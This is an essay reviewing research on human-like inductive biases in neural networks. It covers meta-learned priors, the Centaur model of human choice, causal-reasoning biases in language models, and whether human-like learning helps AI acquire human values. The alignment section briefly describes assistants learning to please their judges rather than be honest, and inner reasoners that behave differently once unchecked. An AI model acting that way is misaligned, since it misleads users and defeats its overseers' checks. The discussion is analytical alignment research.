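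Ordinary English tests for side effects of meta-training because it differs greatly from strings such as ACCB. The networks learned from 8.6 million words that parents had said to their children. The meta-trained network reached a perplexity of 19.66 and the standard one 19.75 (lower is better). An earlier version of the paper (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) also gives results for less data. With half the words, the meta-trained network scored 22.7 and the standard one 23.4. With a thirty-second of the words and a much smaller network, the scores were 51.2 and 57.4. Meta-training did not make perplexity substantially worse at any network size or amount of data tested.

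This is good evidence against the idea that a strong bias must make a network worse at ordinary tasks. But the meta-trained network did have some losses that are not visible in the averages. It was much better than the standard network at some grammatical patterns and much worse at others, and McCoy and Griffiths found few clear reasons why. The main difference with a clear reason was on sentences with repeated structures, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". The meta-trained network's bias includes an operation for repetition, and the network handled deeper nesting better than the standard network in most tests.

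It is less clear that the bias is human. The preference for short rules comes from a theory of how people might learn language, and the researchers did not measure how closely the network's answers matched people's.

### What the network acquired

To check that the network had taken on the intended bias, McCoy and Griffiths left operations out of the meta-training. A network meta-trained without the repetition operation needed more examples to learn formal languages that involve repetition. The effects on English were harder to predict. A sentence just seen influenced the full network more than the standard one. The researchers had expected this to come from an operation that copies strings, but removing that operation made no difference.

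In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) tried to give networks a prior unlike the one attributed to people. They created 5,000 formal languages and meta-trained some networks mostly on languages with short descriptions and others mostly on languages with longer ones. The two groups generalised equally well. If the networks had learned to prefer the kind of rule they trained on, the second group should have done worse, because a preference for complicated rules favours memorising the examples.

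Meta-training on a single language helped as much as meta-training on all 5,000, provided the language required counting or similar memory. In one such language, every string has equal numbers of a, b and c, in that order, such as aabbcc. Languages that did not require this kind of memory helped little. A related type of network that cannot keep exact counts gained nothing from meta-training. Goodale and colleagues conclude that meta-training gives networks useful mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a preference for simplicity. However, they did not look for counters inside the networks. Their "complex" languages were also only of medium complexity, so a stronger preference for complexity might still do harm.

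If they are right, that could explain why performance on English did not suffer. A preference for short rules gives wrong answers wherever the longer rule is correct. A counter makes certain rules easier to learn, and a network may be able to leave it unused when a task doesn't involve counting. Adding an ability like this may therefore harm performance on other tasks less than adding a preference would, but its success is also weaker evidence that human preferences are harmless.

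Another objection is that starting weights are not a prior. A Bayesian prior influences the result for as long as learning lasts, whereas starting weights only determine where training begins. They still count as an inductive bias, but longer training may erase their influence. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on one of McCoy and Griffiths' networks. The original experiments stopped after 6 to 15 passes through small sets of examples. When Well and colleagues continued for about 50 passes, the network fitted its examples more and more closely and got worse at predicting new strings.

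They also argue that the original score was too generous, because it considered only the 25 most common strings in each language, many of which appear in training. In one language, each string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. After 1,000 examples with at most 16 of each letter, the network had a perfect score. But it predicted the end of a string correctly only up to 38 a's, and ended longer strings too early. The Bayesian program learned the exact rule and could handle any length. Meta-training did help the network generalise well beyond its examples, but not in the way the Bayesian program does.

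A second critique, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, argues that the simulations don't show rapid learning of English either. The 0.09 difference in perplexity on the full dataset fits that criticism, though the gains with less data are larger.

Other methods try to learn a prior in the stricter sense of a probability distribution over a network's weights, rather than a single starting point. In *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) learn such a prior from a collection of datasets. A developer could in principle choose datasets that reflect human expectations. A bias installed this way might last longer in training, and so might any performance losses it causes.

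### Far from the training tasks

The clearest losses appeared in a test whose tasks contradicted what the networks had learned to expect. Bencomo and colleagues, who found that good starting weights remove most of the difference between architectures on a simple concept task, also taught networks to compute remainders. Each task had a hidden divisor, and the network had to infer from examples what remainder a number leaves. The divisors ran from 1 to 20 in meta-training and from 21 to 40 in the hardest test.

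The table shows the average squared error after 100 examples and one training step. The 100 examples covered every number from 0 to 99, with slight noise, so each network had been trained on approximately the right answer to every test question.

| Architecture | Meta-trained, divisors 1–20 | Meta-trained, divisors 21–40 | Random start, divisors 21–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.10 | 52 | 41 |
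| Convolutional | 0.13 | 55 | 43 |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 0.02 | 113 | 38 |
| Transformer | 0.20 | 78 | 43 |

The networks were almost perfect on divisors like those in meta-training, but on larger ones they all did worse than the same architectures starting from random weights. The recurrent network, which had the lowest error on familiar divisors, had the highest on the larger ones. Its error there was greater than the roughly 80 it would have got by always guessing the average remainder. Bencomo and colleagues plotted its answers and found that they followed the patterns of small divisors even when the examples clearly pointed to a different divisor.

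A Bayesian learner that gave even a little weight to larger divisors would have revised its conclusion after 100 examples. The networks had trained only on small divisors and had only one step to adapt. Longer training might have corrected them, but meta-training had prepared them for a single step.

These biases came from arithmetic, not from people, so the errors don't measure how much a human bias would hurt performance. They do show that a learned bias can be worse than none on tasks outside the range it was learned from. How well a bias transfers depends heavily on how far the new tasks are from the training tasks. When Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained on odd divisors and tested on even ones within the same range, errors rose but stayed well below those of networks with random starting weights.

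The breadth of the training tasks also matters, more for some architectures than for others. In another experiment, networks learned to recognise 20 unfamiliar handwritten characters from five examples of each. After meta-training on 30 alphabets, a transformer was right 90% of the time. After meta-training on only the 12 ancient ones, its accuracy fell to 55%, while a convolutional network's fell only from 95% to 90%. The convolutional network has a built-in bias suited to images, so it depended less on the breadth of meta-training. Even with the narrower training, the transformer did better than one that started from random weights, which reached 12%.

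A developer who uses meta-learning to give a learner human expectations could therefore limit the loss of performance on tasks that don't fit them by including some of those tasks in training. An easy test would be to train agents in the tile game on both human and machine boards while they predict human descriptions.

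## Can a model copy human choices without copying human mistakes?

Some human judgements are mistakes by the standard of the task itself. Suppose a participant in an experiment can have three points for certain or an 80% chance of four. Many people take the three points, but the gamble is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points on average, so anyone who faces many such choices and wants the most points should take it.

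Prospect theory, an account of risky choice from behavioural economics, explains part of this with a curve that turns the real probability a of winning into the weight people give it:

Ω(a) = a^γ / (a^γ + (1 − a)^γ)^(1/γ)

At γ = 1 the weight equals the probability, but most people have a lower γ. With γ = 0.6, an 80% chance counts as about 60%, so the gamble seems worth only 2.4 points. A 1% chance counts as almost 6%, which would make a lottery ticket look better than it is.

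To predict human choices, a model must learn that people take the three points. This may or may not make its answers worse when someone asks which option yields more.

### Ten million choices

The largest attempt to train a model on human choices is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They rewrote as text 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10.7 million choices, such as which slot machine to play, which lottery to choose, or which of three objects was the odd one out. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, using LoRA modules 0.15% of its size. The training loss counted only the words that recorded a participant's choice.

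A tenth of the participants were held out for testing. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood of people's choices, where lower is better. The last column gives the score of a psychological model built for that kind of experiment.

| Test | Llama | Centaur | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story (magic carpets, not spaceships) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
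| Three slot machines, a number absent from training | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions based on a law school admission test | 1.92 | 1.65 | None |

In the first row, the typical probability given to the choice a person made rose from 56% to 64%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Versions of Llama fine-tuned in other ways, such as to follow instructions, predicted people's choices no better than the original, so the improvement came from the human data.

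In the last row, Centaur may do slightly worse than guessing uniformly. If the questions kept that test's usual five options, a model that gave each option the same probability would score ln 5 ≈ 1.61. Binz and colleagues also tried six experiments of kinds missing from the training data. Centaur's fit was better than Llama's in all six, though in one the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.144).

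### What happened to Centaur's other abilities

Centaur's scores did not differ significantly from Llama's on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, including school arithmetic and exam questions. Centaur did better (p = 0.021) on a sixth test, TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model repeats common human falsehoods, so training on human choices did not make Centaur repeat more of them. But Binz and colleagues used a condensed version of these tests, which can miss a small loss in performance.

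Copying people even raised performance on some tasks. In separate psychology experiments that scored how well the player did, Centaur beat Llama on all six measures, and three of the differences were statistically significant. The largest gain came in a game with two slot machines, where a good player sometimes tries the less familiar machine to learn about it, as people do and many language models don't. In a simulation of that game, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8.

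Centaur shares at least one human failure. In an earlier study, people predicted the moves of either human players or an artificial agent in economic games. They did much worse with the agent, even though its moves statistically matched the humans' moves. Centaur predicted the humans' moves correctly 64% of the time and the agent's 35% of the time. Binz and colleagues count this as a success, since they wanted a model that behaves like a person. Without scores on the same task for Llama, the model they fine-tuned to make Centaur, we can't tell whether fine-tuning caused the weakness.

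None of the general tests covers advice about risk, the most obvious place to expect a loss in performance. Centaur learned from transcripts in which a participant presses a key, and it may respond differently to a plain question about which gamble is better. A developer could also switch off the added modules for such questions.

### What the critics dispute

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step toward a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether a model that reproduces human behaviour must share some of the mechanisms behind it. It also argues that nobody can judge a fine-tuned model's performance in experiments without closely examining its training data.

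An analysis in the Centaur paper lends this some support. Centaur normally sees everything a participant has already done in the session. When the researchers had it predict each choice without that history in two of the experiments, it did only about as well as the specialised models and reached roughly half of the fit the researchers estimated was possible. Much of its lead in those experiments therefore came from patterns in people's earlier answers. Some of those patterns may reflect traits such as caution, while others may just be habits such as pressing the same key.

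The simulations partly answer the criticism. In them, the researchers fed Centaur its own choices instead of a real person's, and it still produced human-like behaviour in the games they examined. In one game, it reproduced both the range of participants' strategies and their average. But similar behaviour in a few games does not establish similar mechanisms, and a model that predicts a human mistake for the wrong reason may not predict it in a new setting.

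### When two causes are needed

Models can share human biases without being trained to. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a task from developmental psychology. A machine lights up when certain objects, called "blickets", are on it, and the rule is either that one blicket is enough or that more than one must be on it at once. The researchers turned this into a text game in which the model puts objects on the machine, takes them off, checks the light and decides when to stop. It then has to identify the blickets.

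Models of different families and sizes did well when one blicket was enough to activate the machine and much worse when it took more than one. Changing the prompt did not remove the gap.

In a second experiment, the models only read about what someone else had tried. Objects A and B each did nothing alone, but A and C together turned on the light. Either C works by itself, or A and C are both needed. A learner who calls A a blicket must be assuming that both are needed. The models' answers resembled those of adults, who tend to assume that C works by itself, rather than those of children.

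Both explanations fit so far, so the choice between them is an inductive bias in the strict sense, not a mistake. But in the game, a player can find out which is right by putting C on the machine alone. A player who hardly considers the second rule has little reason to try this, and the bias then becomes an error.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the loss in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*. They gave adults and six newer models four objects. Objects that worked the machine were called "nexioms" instead of the well-known "blickets". Under each rule, each model played 24 games and 51 adults played. The table shows how often players identified both the rule and exactly the right objects.

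| Player | One is enough | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% |
| Adults | 94% | 67% |

Some of this gap comes from the task. When one blicket is enough to turn on the light, a single test can identify it, but finding a pair takes more tests. GX-Chen and colleagues allowed for this by comparing the models with a random player, and the best models still explored less efficiently when the machine needed more than one blicket. Most of the gap was gone in GPT-5, a 2025 model, so a capable model does not have to share the bias.

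The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose leaves the model's weights alone:

1. The model lists possible explanations, and the program throws out duplicates.
2. Every remaining explanation gets the same weight, however unlikely the model would have found it.
3. The model picks actions that would rule out as many explanations as possible.
4. It drops those that conflict with what happened, and repeats.

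With enough different explanations on the list, GPT-4o did equally well under both rules in games with eight objects. The procedure made the model better at the task and less like an adult. Equal weights would be a poor choice where evidence is scarce and single causes are more common, but a player who can run more tests loses little by starting with equal weights.

GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models picked up this bias from human text. If so, they did not pick up every human bias. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared more than 20 models with people on 11 causal judgements, and most of the models lacked two typical human biases. One of these appears when either of two causes could explain an effect, as when rain or a sprinkler could explain a wet lawn. Learning that it rained should make the sprinkler less likely, but people lower their estimate of the sprinkler's probability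 too little.

### A skewed sense of probability in training

A human distortion might also be useful. Developers often improve a trained language model by training it further on scored answers. These answers can come from a fixed collection (offline training), or the model can keep writing new ones (online training), which takes much longer but usually works better. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) proposes that online training works better partly because it resembles the distorted way people perceive probability.

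Their argument treats an answer somewhat like a sum of money won or lost. Its value is

z = log(probability under the current model / probability under a reference model)

An earlier method, *KTO* (2024), applied prospect theory's treatment of gains and losses to this quantity but left the probabilities undistorted. Liu and colleagues add the curve Ω to distort them. They assume that people overestimate how often a model will produce extreme answers, just as they overestimate the chance of a jackpot, and argue that training should sample answers in those distorted proportions. Answers the model has just written come closer to these proportions than answers from another model. They also prove that "clipping", a standard step in online training that ignores very large changes in a token's probability, is a limiting case of sampling with this distortion.

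If so, a developer could get the same benefit from a fixed collection. The humanline method makes two changes to ordinary training. Every k steps, it replaces the reference model with the previous version of the model in training. It also divides each token's probability under the model in training by its probability under the reference model, and clips this ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss. A token whose probability has risen from 0.02 to 0.10 has a ratio of 5, so it stops affecting the weights until an update to the reference model brings the ratio back below 4.48.

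Llama 3 8B's win rates against a stronger model were 1.3 to 1.6 times as high with online training as with offline training. Humanline closed this gap using the offline data. Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* reports that the win rate rose from just over 15% to roughly 25%. With one common training method, humanline was more than six times faster than the online version. On mathematics problems, a small model that wrote new answers only once every 64 steps reached 59.3% accuracy, the same as fully online training.

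These are savings in time and money more than gains in ability, since adding humanline to online training improved it only slightly. The offline answers also had to be good enough. Training on the quarter to which the original model assigned the lowest probability gave clearly worse results.

It is much less certain that the human distortion caused the improvement. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, which doesn't distort probability. Clipping closed the rest of the gap, but engineers already used it to keep training stable, and it could work even if the theory that inspired the method is wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that prospect theory may not extend from money to the outputs of a language model. They did not measure how people perceive those outputs, or whether the trained models judged risks more like people do. The Humanline results therefore can't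 show how much performance a model would lose if it were given a human sense of probability. Developers have still used the method. According to Chicago Booth, Ethayarajh notes that the team behind GLM-5, a Chinese coding model, combined it with online training.

### Human moves without the blunders

Games allow a cleaner test, because the result of the game shows which moves were mistakes. By 2021 programs had long been stronger than people at chess and Go, but their moves were often hard for people to understand. Networks trained to imitate people were easier to understand but weaker. The best of these in chess was Maia, whose versions each learned from about ten million online games between players with similar skill ratings. The weakest versions play better than the people they imitate, because individual players' odd mistakes average out. The strongest version plays worse than the people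 it imitates, except in very fast games, because it chooses moves without looking ahead, while strong players look ahead whenever they have time.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, let such networks look ahead while holding them close to human play. In its simplest form, the program chooses move probabilities π that maximise

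expected result − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

where τ(a) is the probability that the imitating network gives to move a. The best solution makes π(a) proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the expected result after move a. The search they used for chess and Go does approximately the same with a slightly different measure of distance.

Suppose people play a natural move 60% of the time, an odd-looking one 10% and a blunder 30%, and that these moves win 50%, 52% and 10% of games. The formula then gives:

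| λ | Natural move | Odd-looking move | Blunder | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60% | 10% | 30% | 38% |
| 1 | 66% | 11% | 22% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 17% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 45% | 55% | 0% | 51% |
| Search only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 52% |

At λ = 0.1, the program almost never plays the blunder, and it is still much more likely to play the natural move than the odd-looking one. The penalty keeps the program close to human habits when moves have similar value, but when a move is really bad, its expected result outweighs the penalty. With an even weaker penalty, the program wins hardly any more games and its play no longer looks human.

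The real results follow a similar pattern. The table shows how often the program's first choice matched the person's move, for two groups of chess players and for Go professionals. In Jacob and colleagues' search, a higher value of the constant c means a stronger pull toward the imitating network.

| Setting | Chess, rated 1100 | Chess, rated 1900 | Go professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 51.1% | 53.2% | 57.8% |
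| c = 10 | 51.2% | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| c = 5 | 51.3% | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| c = 2 | 50.8% | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| c = 1 | 49.5% | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| c = 0.5 | 47.4% | 52.4% | 57.1% |

Jacob and colleagues also had the program with search play 1,000 games at each setting against the same network without search, using the 1900 version of Maia and the Go network. Search improved both prediction and strength at most settings. At some, the program won more than 90% of its games while still predicting human moves better than the network alone. Search could improve both because good players look ahead, which the imitating network had missed.

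The trade-off appears sooner for weaker players, whose choices can't be predicted well without copying their mistakes. At c = 2, search already predicts the 1100 group worse than imitation does, but c = 2 is the best setting for predicting the 1900 group.

The opponents in these games were the same networks without search, so the win rates don't show how the programs would do against people. But in a version of Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, where players couldn't send messages, the method also predicted human moves as accurately as imitation and played much better.

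### Adaptation, limit or error

People seem to blunder in chess mostly because they can calculate only so far in the time they have. A machine that can search further gains nothing by copying those blunders unless it is meant to predict human moves.

The preference for single causes is harder to classify as an adaptation or an error. As a starting assumption, it may be an adaptation if most everyday things have causes that work alone. It isn't a fixed limit of the human mind, because children don't seem to have it. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) cites earlier work in which children given enough evidence handled both rules equally well. In adults, it also depends on the circumstances. When both nexioms were needed, Samiei and colleagues found that 69% of adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects, against 45%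 of adults who watched the same tests. Both groups had the same evidence, so many of those who only watched failed because they used it incorrectly. A developer could keep the starting assumption and make sure that evidence can overturn it.

Centaur's training rewarded every correct prediction equally, whether the person had chosen well or badly. Many of the experiments record the points people won, so a developer could treat Centaur as the imitating network and add a term for points, as Jacob and colleagues did with the results of games.

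That would work for slot machines, but it is harder for the lottery from the start of this section. Someone who takes three certain points may be misjudging the odds, or may understand them and prefer to be safe. Prospect theory describes the two separately, using the weights people give to probabilities for misjudged odds and the value they put on gains and losses for caution. A term for points would train both out of the model, although only misjudging the odds is a mistake.

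## Would human-like learning carry over to human values?

Someone who takes a guaranteed three points over a gamble that pays more on average may dislike risk, and a machine choosing on that person's behalf should respect that preference. The machine has to learn what the person wants from examples that never cover every choice it will face. Alignment researchers hope that human inductive biases would help it choose as the person would when the examples don't cover a choice.

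### The argument and its price

Suppose a company trains an assistant by rewarding answers that its reviewers approve of, and that honest answers nearly always please them. The assistant could learn to be honest or to please whoever is judging, just as the fruit classifier could learn shape or colour. The two rules lead to different answers only later, for instance when a user wants to hear that a bad plan is good. The argument for giving such a system human-like biases has three premises:

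1. The training examples fit many different values.
2. The system's inductive bias determines which of those values it acquires.
3. A human-like bias would select the values that people meant to teach.

Claire Short's review, *Understanding and Aligning a Human-like Inductive Bias with Cognitive Science* (2023), offers the intuition that machine-like biases generalise to other tasks in machine-like ways, and human-like biases in human-like ways. Short is unsure how this would help to solve an alignment problem, and names lost performance as one way the project could fail. *Human inductive biases*, an entry in an online review of alignment research, estimates that only about four full-time researchers work in the area, and counts the AligNet study among the area's results.

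Alignment researchers have a reason to accept somewhat worse performance on other tasks, because a failure to learn human values can be harder to detect. An ordinary test will show that a network has become two points worse at naming dog breeds, but an assistant that has learned to please its judges will pass the tests they mark, and the harm will come afterwards. Human biases are also more likely to be right for learning values than for other tasks, because what people value depends on people. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) accept that non-human representations may be better for some tasks, but argue that learning human values is tied to learning in a human way.

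The acceptable cost has a limit, though. If the safer system is much worse at its job, developers will probably use the other one.

### Searching for assumptions instead of changing the bias

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposed a way to get human generalisation without making the network itself any more human-like. Let D be a large set of past examples with known answers, and D* a set of new questions that may differ from them systematically. The usual approach is to train a network on D and apply it to D*, so the network's own bias determines how it gets from one to the other. Christiano would leave that step to people:

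1. Someone or something writes a note Z, a few pages of background assumptions. For the fruit packer it might state that apples are round and pears taper toward the stem.
2. People judge how plausible the note is in itself, which gives Prior(Z).
3. People answer questions one at a time, taking the note as true. A network f learns to predict their answers.
4. A search finds the note Z* that maximises log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), where the sum runs over all the questions x in D and their known answers y.
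5. People answer a random sample of the new questions with Z* in hand. The network learns to predict these answers too, then handles the rest of D*.

In the fruit example, a note about shape has weight 0.6 and a note about colour has weight 0.3. If every past photograph shows a red apple or a green pear, both notes lead people to the right labels, so the sums tie and the weights put the shape note ahead by ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.7. If the photographs also include three round green pears, and people label each one correctly with probability 0.9 using the colour note and 0.1 using the shape note, the colour note gains 3 × ln 9 ≈ 6.6, which is much more than the shape note's lead. The data can therefore outweigh the human prior, as they should.

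The network only imitates people, and the questions it trains on are drawn at random from the same pool as those it will have to answer. Christiano claims that a network's odd inductive biases do little harm in that situation. Nobody has to read all of D, because people consider one example at a time.

*Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later and more critical account, begins with Christiano's related argument that a bad prior is a safety problem as well as a waste of data. If a network's prior is poor, training may favour a network that contains a better reasoner. That inner reasoner might predict well only because doing so serves some other goal, and might behave quite differently once nobody can check its predictions. The remedy is a prior good enough that finding another would not improve performance in training. Christiano therefore sees competitiveness as part of safety as well as a commercial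 demand.

The proposal has trouble meeting that demand. Searching over notes could be much harder than training a network directly. A person who has read a few pages will also often do worse than one who has practised on the data for years, let alone a network trained on all of it. Christiano suggests letting Z grow into something like a library, which people would consult with help from AI systems that break questions into parts or debate the answer in front of them. In later comments under the post, Christiano expected Z to be about as large as the network's weights and to look a lot like them, and wondered whether the idea partly restated the original problem.

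Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, pointed out that a network could give a catastrophic answer so rarely that it would probably never do so in training. Christiano agreed that the scheme guarantees only good average quality. It also would not stop deliberately altered pictures from fooling an image network. The scheme addresses how a system generalizes from old cases to new ones, and the system's other failures would need separate remedies.

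### Does a model's own bias decide what it values?

Recent experiments on language models test the first two premises fairly directly. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examines an extra stage of training that comes before fine-tuning and is meant to give a model the right values in advance. In one set of experiments, the fine-tuning examples fitted two different motivations, and the researchers tested the models in situations where the two led to different actions. The extra stage could influence which action a model chose, so the choice did not depend only on the fine-tuning examples. But a small amount of conflicting fine-tuning data undid the effect. The effect was also weaker when the extra stage only described a behaviour without showing an example of it. A bias installed this way seems to guide a model when the later data are ambiguous, but it is quickly overridden by data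 that conflict with it.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured what else changes when a model learns a single value. They took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, and fine-tuned four open models on one value at a time. They then tested each model in scenarios where two values called for different actions. If a is the share of conflicts in which a model followed some other value before training, and a′ the share afterwards, the effect on that value is

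(a′ − a) / (1 − a) for a rise, and (a′ − a) / a for a fall

Suppose training on empathy changes how often a model sides with honesty. A rise from 60% to 70% scores 0.25 because it covers a quarter of the distance to 100%, and a fall from 60% to 45% scores −0.25 because it covers a quarter of the distance to 0%.

The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted how training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarities computed from the model's internal activity, recorded as it gave answers that supported or opposed each value, were much better predictors. Their correlation reached 0.45, out of a possible maximum of about 0.89 for any such measure. Training on a value can also have unwelcome side effects. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues cite a finding that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

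These results support the premise that a model's representations shape what it learns from lessons about values. They don't show that the model connects values differently from people, because a text-comparison program, not people, rated how similar the descriptions were. People might also associate empathy with indulging a friend's conspiracy theory.

### Learning morals from similarity

The premise that a human-like bias would select the intended values is the hardest to test, and Wynn and colleagues came closest to doing so. Their motivating example is a robot assistant whose owner scolds it for taking candy without paying. The robot should then avoid other kinds of theft too, without having to commit each one first.

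Whether it does depends on what it considers similar. Suppose the robot already knows the scores of two actions, y₁ and y₂, measured from a neutral zero. If a new action has similarity s to each of them, and they have similarity r to each other, a standard learning method predicts

s · (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + r)

Let stealing candy score −40 and leaving a taxi without paying −30, with r = 0.4. People might judge stealing a coin from a shopkeeper to have a similarity of 0.7 to both, and so predict a score of −35. A robot that puts the similarity at 0.1 predicts −5, so it rates taking the coin as only slightly wrong.

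Wynn and colleagues wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or going to a concert with one's daughter. They asked 200 people to rate the actions from 0 to 100 for morality, honesty, fairness or one of seven other qualities, and another 200 to rate how similar pairs of actions were. A simple learning program then made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions. After each choice, it received the chosen action's average human rating with a little noise added. Afterwards, it chose among the other 25 actions without feedback. The program used fixed similarity scores from one of 20 language models. The correlation between these scores and people's similarity ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40.

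Programs with more human-like similarities tended to choose more highly rated actions when learning about morality. The correlation between how closely a program matched humans and its average morality score was 0.36 during learning and 0.63 on new actions. The pattern on new actions was similar for eight of the other nine qualities. While learning about morality, the more human-like programs chose slightly more actions rated below 50, but Wynn and colleagues report that most of these were only just below 50 and that seriously bad choices became rarer.

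The most human-like similarities came from versions of GPT-4, which were also among the most capable models, so general quality could explain the correlation. The researchers therefore shifted each model's similarities step by step toward people's. Every model improved, which is much better evidence that the human similarities themselves helped.

They also ran a control in which the program had to learn the length of each description, which has nothing to do with values. The table compares human similarities with similarities based only on length. A bad choice is one that scored below 50, and each phase had 1,000 choices.

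| What the program had to learn | Similarities | Score while learning | Bad choices while learning | Score on new actions | Bad choices on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | Human | 80 | 38 | 71 | 18 |
| Morality | Length | 44 | 594 | 52 | 438 |
| Length | Human | 70 | 72 | 48 | 476 |
| Length | Length | 80 | 31 | 44 | 531 |

The program scored ten points lower with human similarities when it was learning about length. On new actions, neither kind of similarity worked well for length, which the researchers attributed to how they happened to divide the actions. The lower score is a real loss on another task, but the program could hold only one set of similarities and could not adjust it, whereas a large network has room for both kinds.

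The experiment supports the alignment argument less than it seems to. People judged the similarity of the same 50 actions whose morality the program had to learn, and someone comparing a theft with not paying for a taxi may already be thinking about right and wrong. The result shows that knowing how people group actions helps a learner predict how they judge those actions, but not that a network trained on people's judgements of photographs, or on their reading times, would learn morality any better. The little evidence on transfer between such distant areas is discouraging. The model that learned people's judgements of block towers did not become more human-like even on questions about cause and effect.

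It is also unclear how much a closer match to human similarity judgments would help current models. When nine chat models played the same game directly, the correlation between human match and average morality score was only 0.10. Most of them averaged less than one immoral choice per game, which left little room for improvement. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to the models' extensive training on human preferences and suggest that a harder task would be a better test.

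A more modest claim is easier to defend. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that a system has to share people's concepts before it can learn their values. They study systems that infer what people want from what they do. For example, a worker might always carry fruit to a distant bin because a stack of crates hides the nearer one. An observer who assumes the worker knows about both bins will conclude that the worker dislikes the nearer one, and more observations like this would only make the observer more confident in the mistake. Rane and colleagues show that such mistakes can be systematic, and propose inferring a person's concepts and values together. On this account, human-like concepts are necessary for learning human values, but they may be far from sufficient.

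### Shared biases, different values

Nearly everyone applies a newly learned noun to other objects of the same shape, yet people disagree about whether it is right to eat meat. Shared inductive biases evidently don't lead people to the same values, at least not when their experiences differ. A defender of the argument can reply that a human-like learner would still end up with values within the human range, which would be better than many alternatives. But someone would have to decide where in that range its values should fall, and human inductive biases don't determine the answer.

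Averaging people's ratings hides their disagreements. Wynn and colleagues trained their programs on the mean of 20 people's ratings, all from English speakers in the United States. Matching people more closely helped the programs judge new actions on every quality except difficulty, and the researchers suspect this is because difficulty depends so much on who is acting. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) accounts for disagreement by giving a language model each moral dilemma as many times as there were human judges, then comparing the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share. If 60% of people accept an action and the model accepts it every time, the model agrees with the majority, but its acceptance rate is 40 percentage points too high.

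Short warns against instilling every human bias, since some are prejudiced or discriminatory, and the AligNet researchers made a similar point about flaws in human judgement. A deeper objection is that learning as people do may do little to make an AI care about others as people do. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* imagines an AI that learns as the human brain does, and expects it to be a "ruthless sociopath" unless its designers also give it suitable drives. On that account, people's kindness grows out of innate rewards, such as pleasure at a friend's happiness or at other people's approval. A preference for shape or short rules does not give a system a reason to care about suffering.

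Copying the drives as well would cause other problems. People can also enjoy an enemy's pain, and the *Notes* recommend leaving that out. Even sympathy could lead a very powerful system to keep everyone permanently drugged and blissful. Some human virtues may depend on human circumstances. If people are honest partly because they might be caught, a machine that could never be caught might not stay honest. The *Notes* include the optimist's reply that people also take pride in being honest when nobody is watching.

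### Cases that no person has met

One argument for human-like generalisation is strongest where people have no settled view. Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, considers whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend our moral concepts to that question, but people may still want them extended in their own way. In mathematics and science, any competent reasoner might reach the same answers, but here an answer would be right partly because it was reached by generalising as humans do. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, adds that people differ both in their values and in how they extend them.

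Carlsmith argues that a system need not copy people exactly, as long as it behaves well in the cases that count. An AI with a slightly inhuman idea of honesty could be honest enough in practice, and it wouldn't need subtle philosophy to recognise that it shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives. On many harder questions, it could ask people. Carlsmith's earlier essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that human-like motives don't guarantee safety either, because even small flaws in them could matter a great deal if a system pursued those motives with extreme force.

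Manipulation is Carlsmith's main example of a concept that an AI may soon have to understand as humans do. An AI much smarter than its users could influence them in ways they have never encountered and can't understand, so they couldn't reliably tell it which ones are acceptable. Asking them would not help much if the wording of the question swayed their answer. Carlsmith expects sufficiently capable systems to work out how people would apply the concept to new cases, whatever biases the systems start with, and thinks it will be harder to get them to act on that understanding. Before then, a human-like inductive bias could still help weaker systems that have to learn the concept from few examples.
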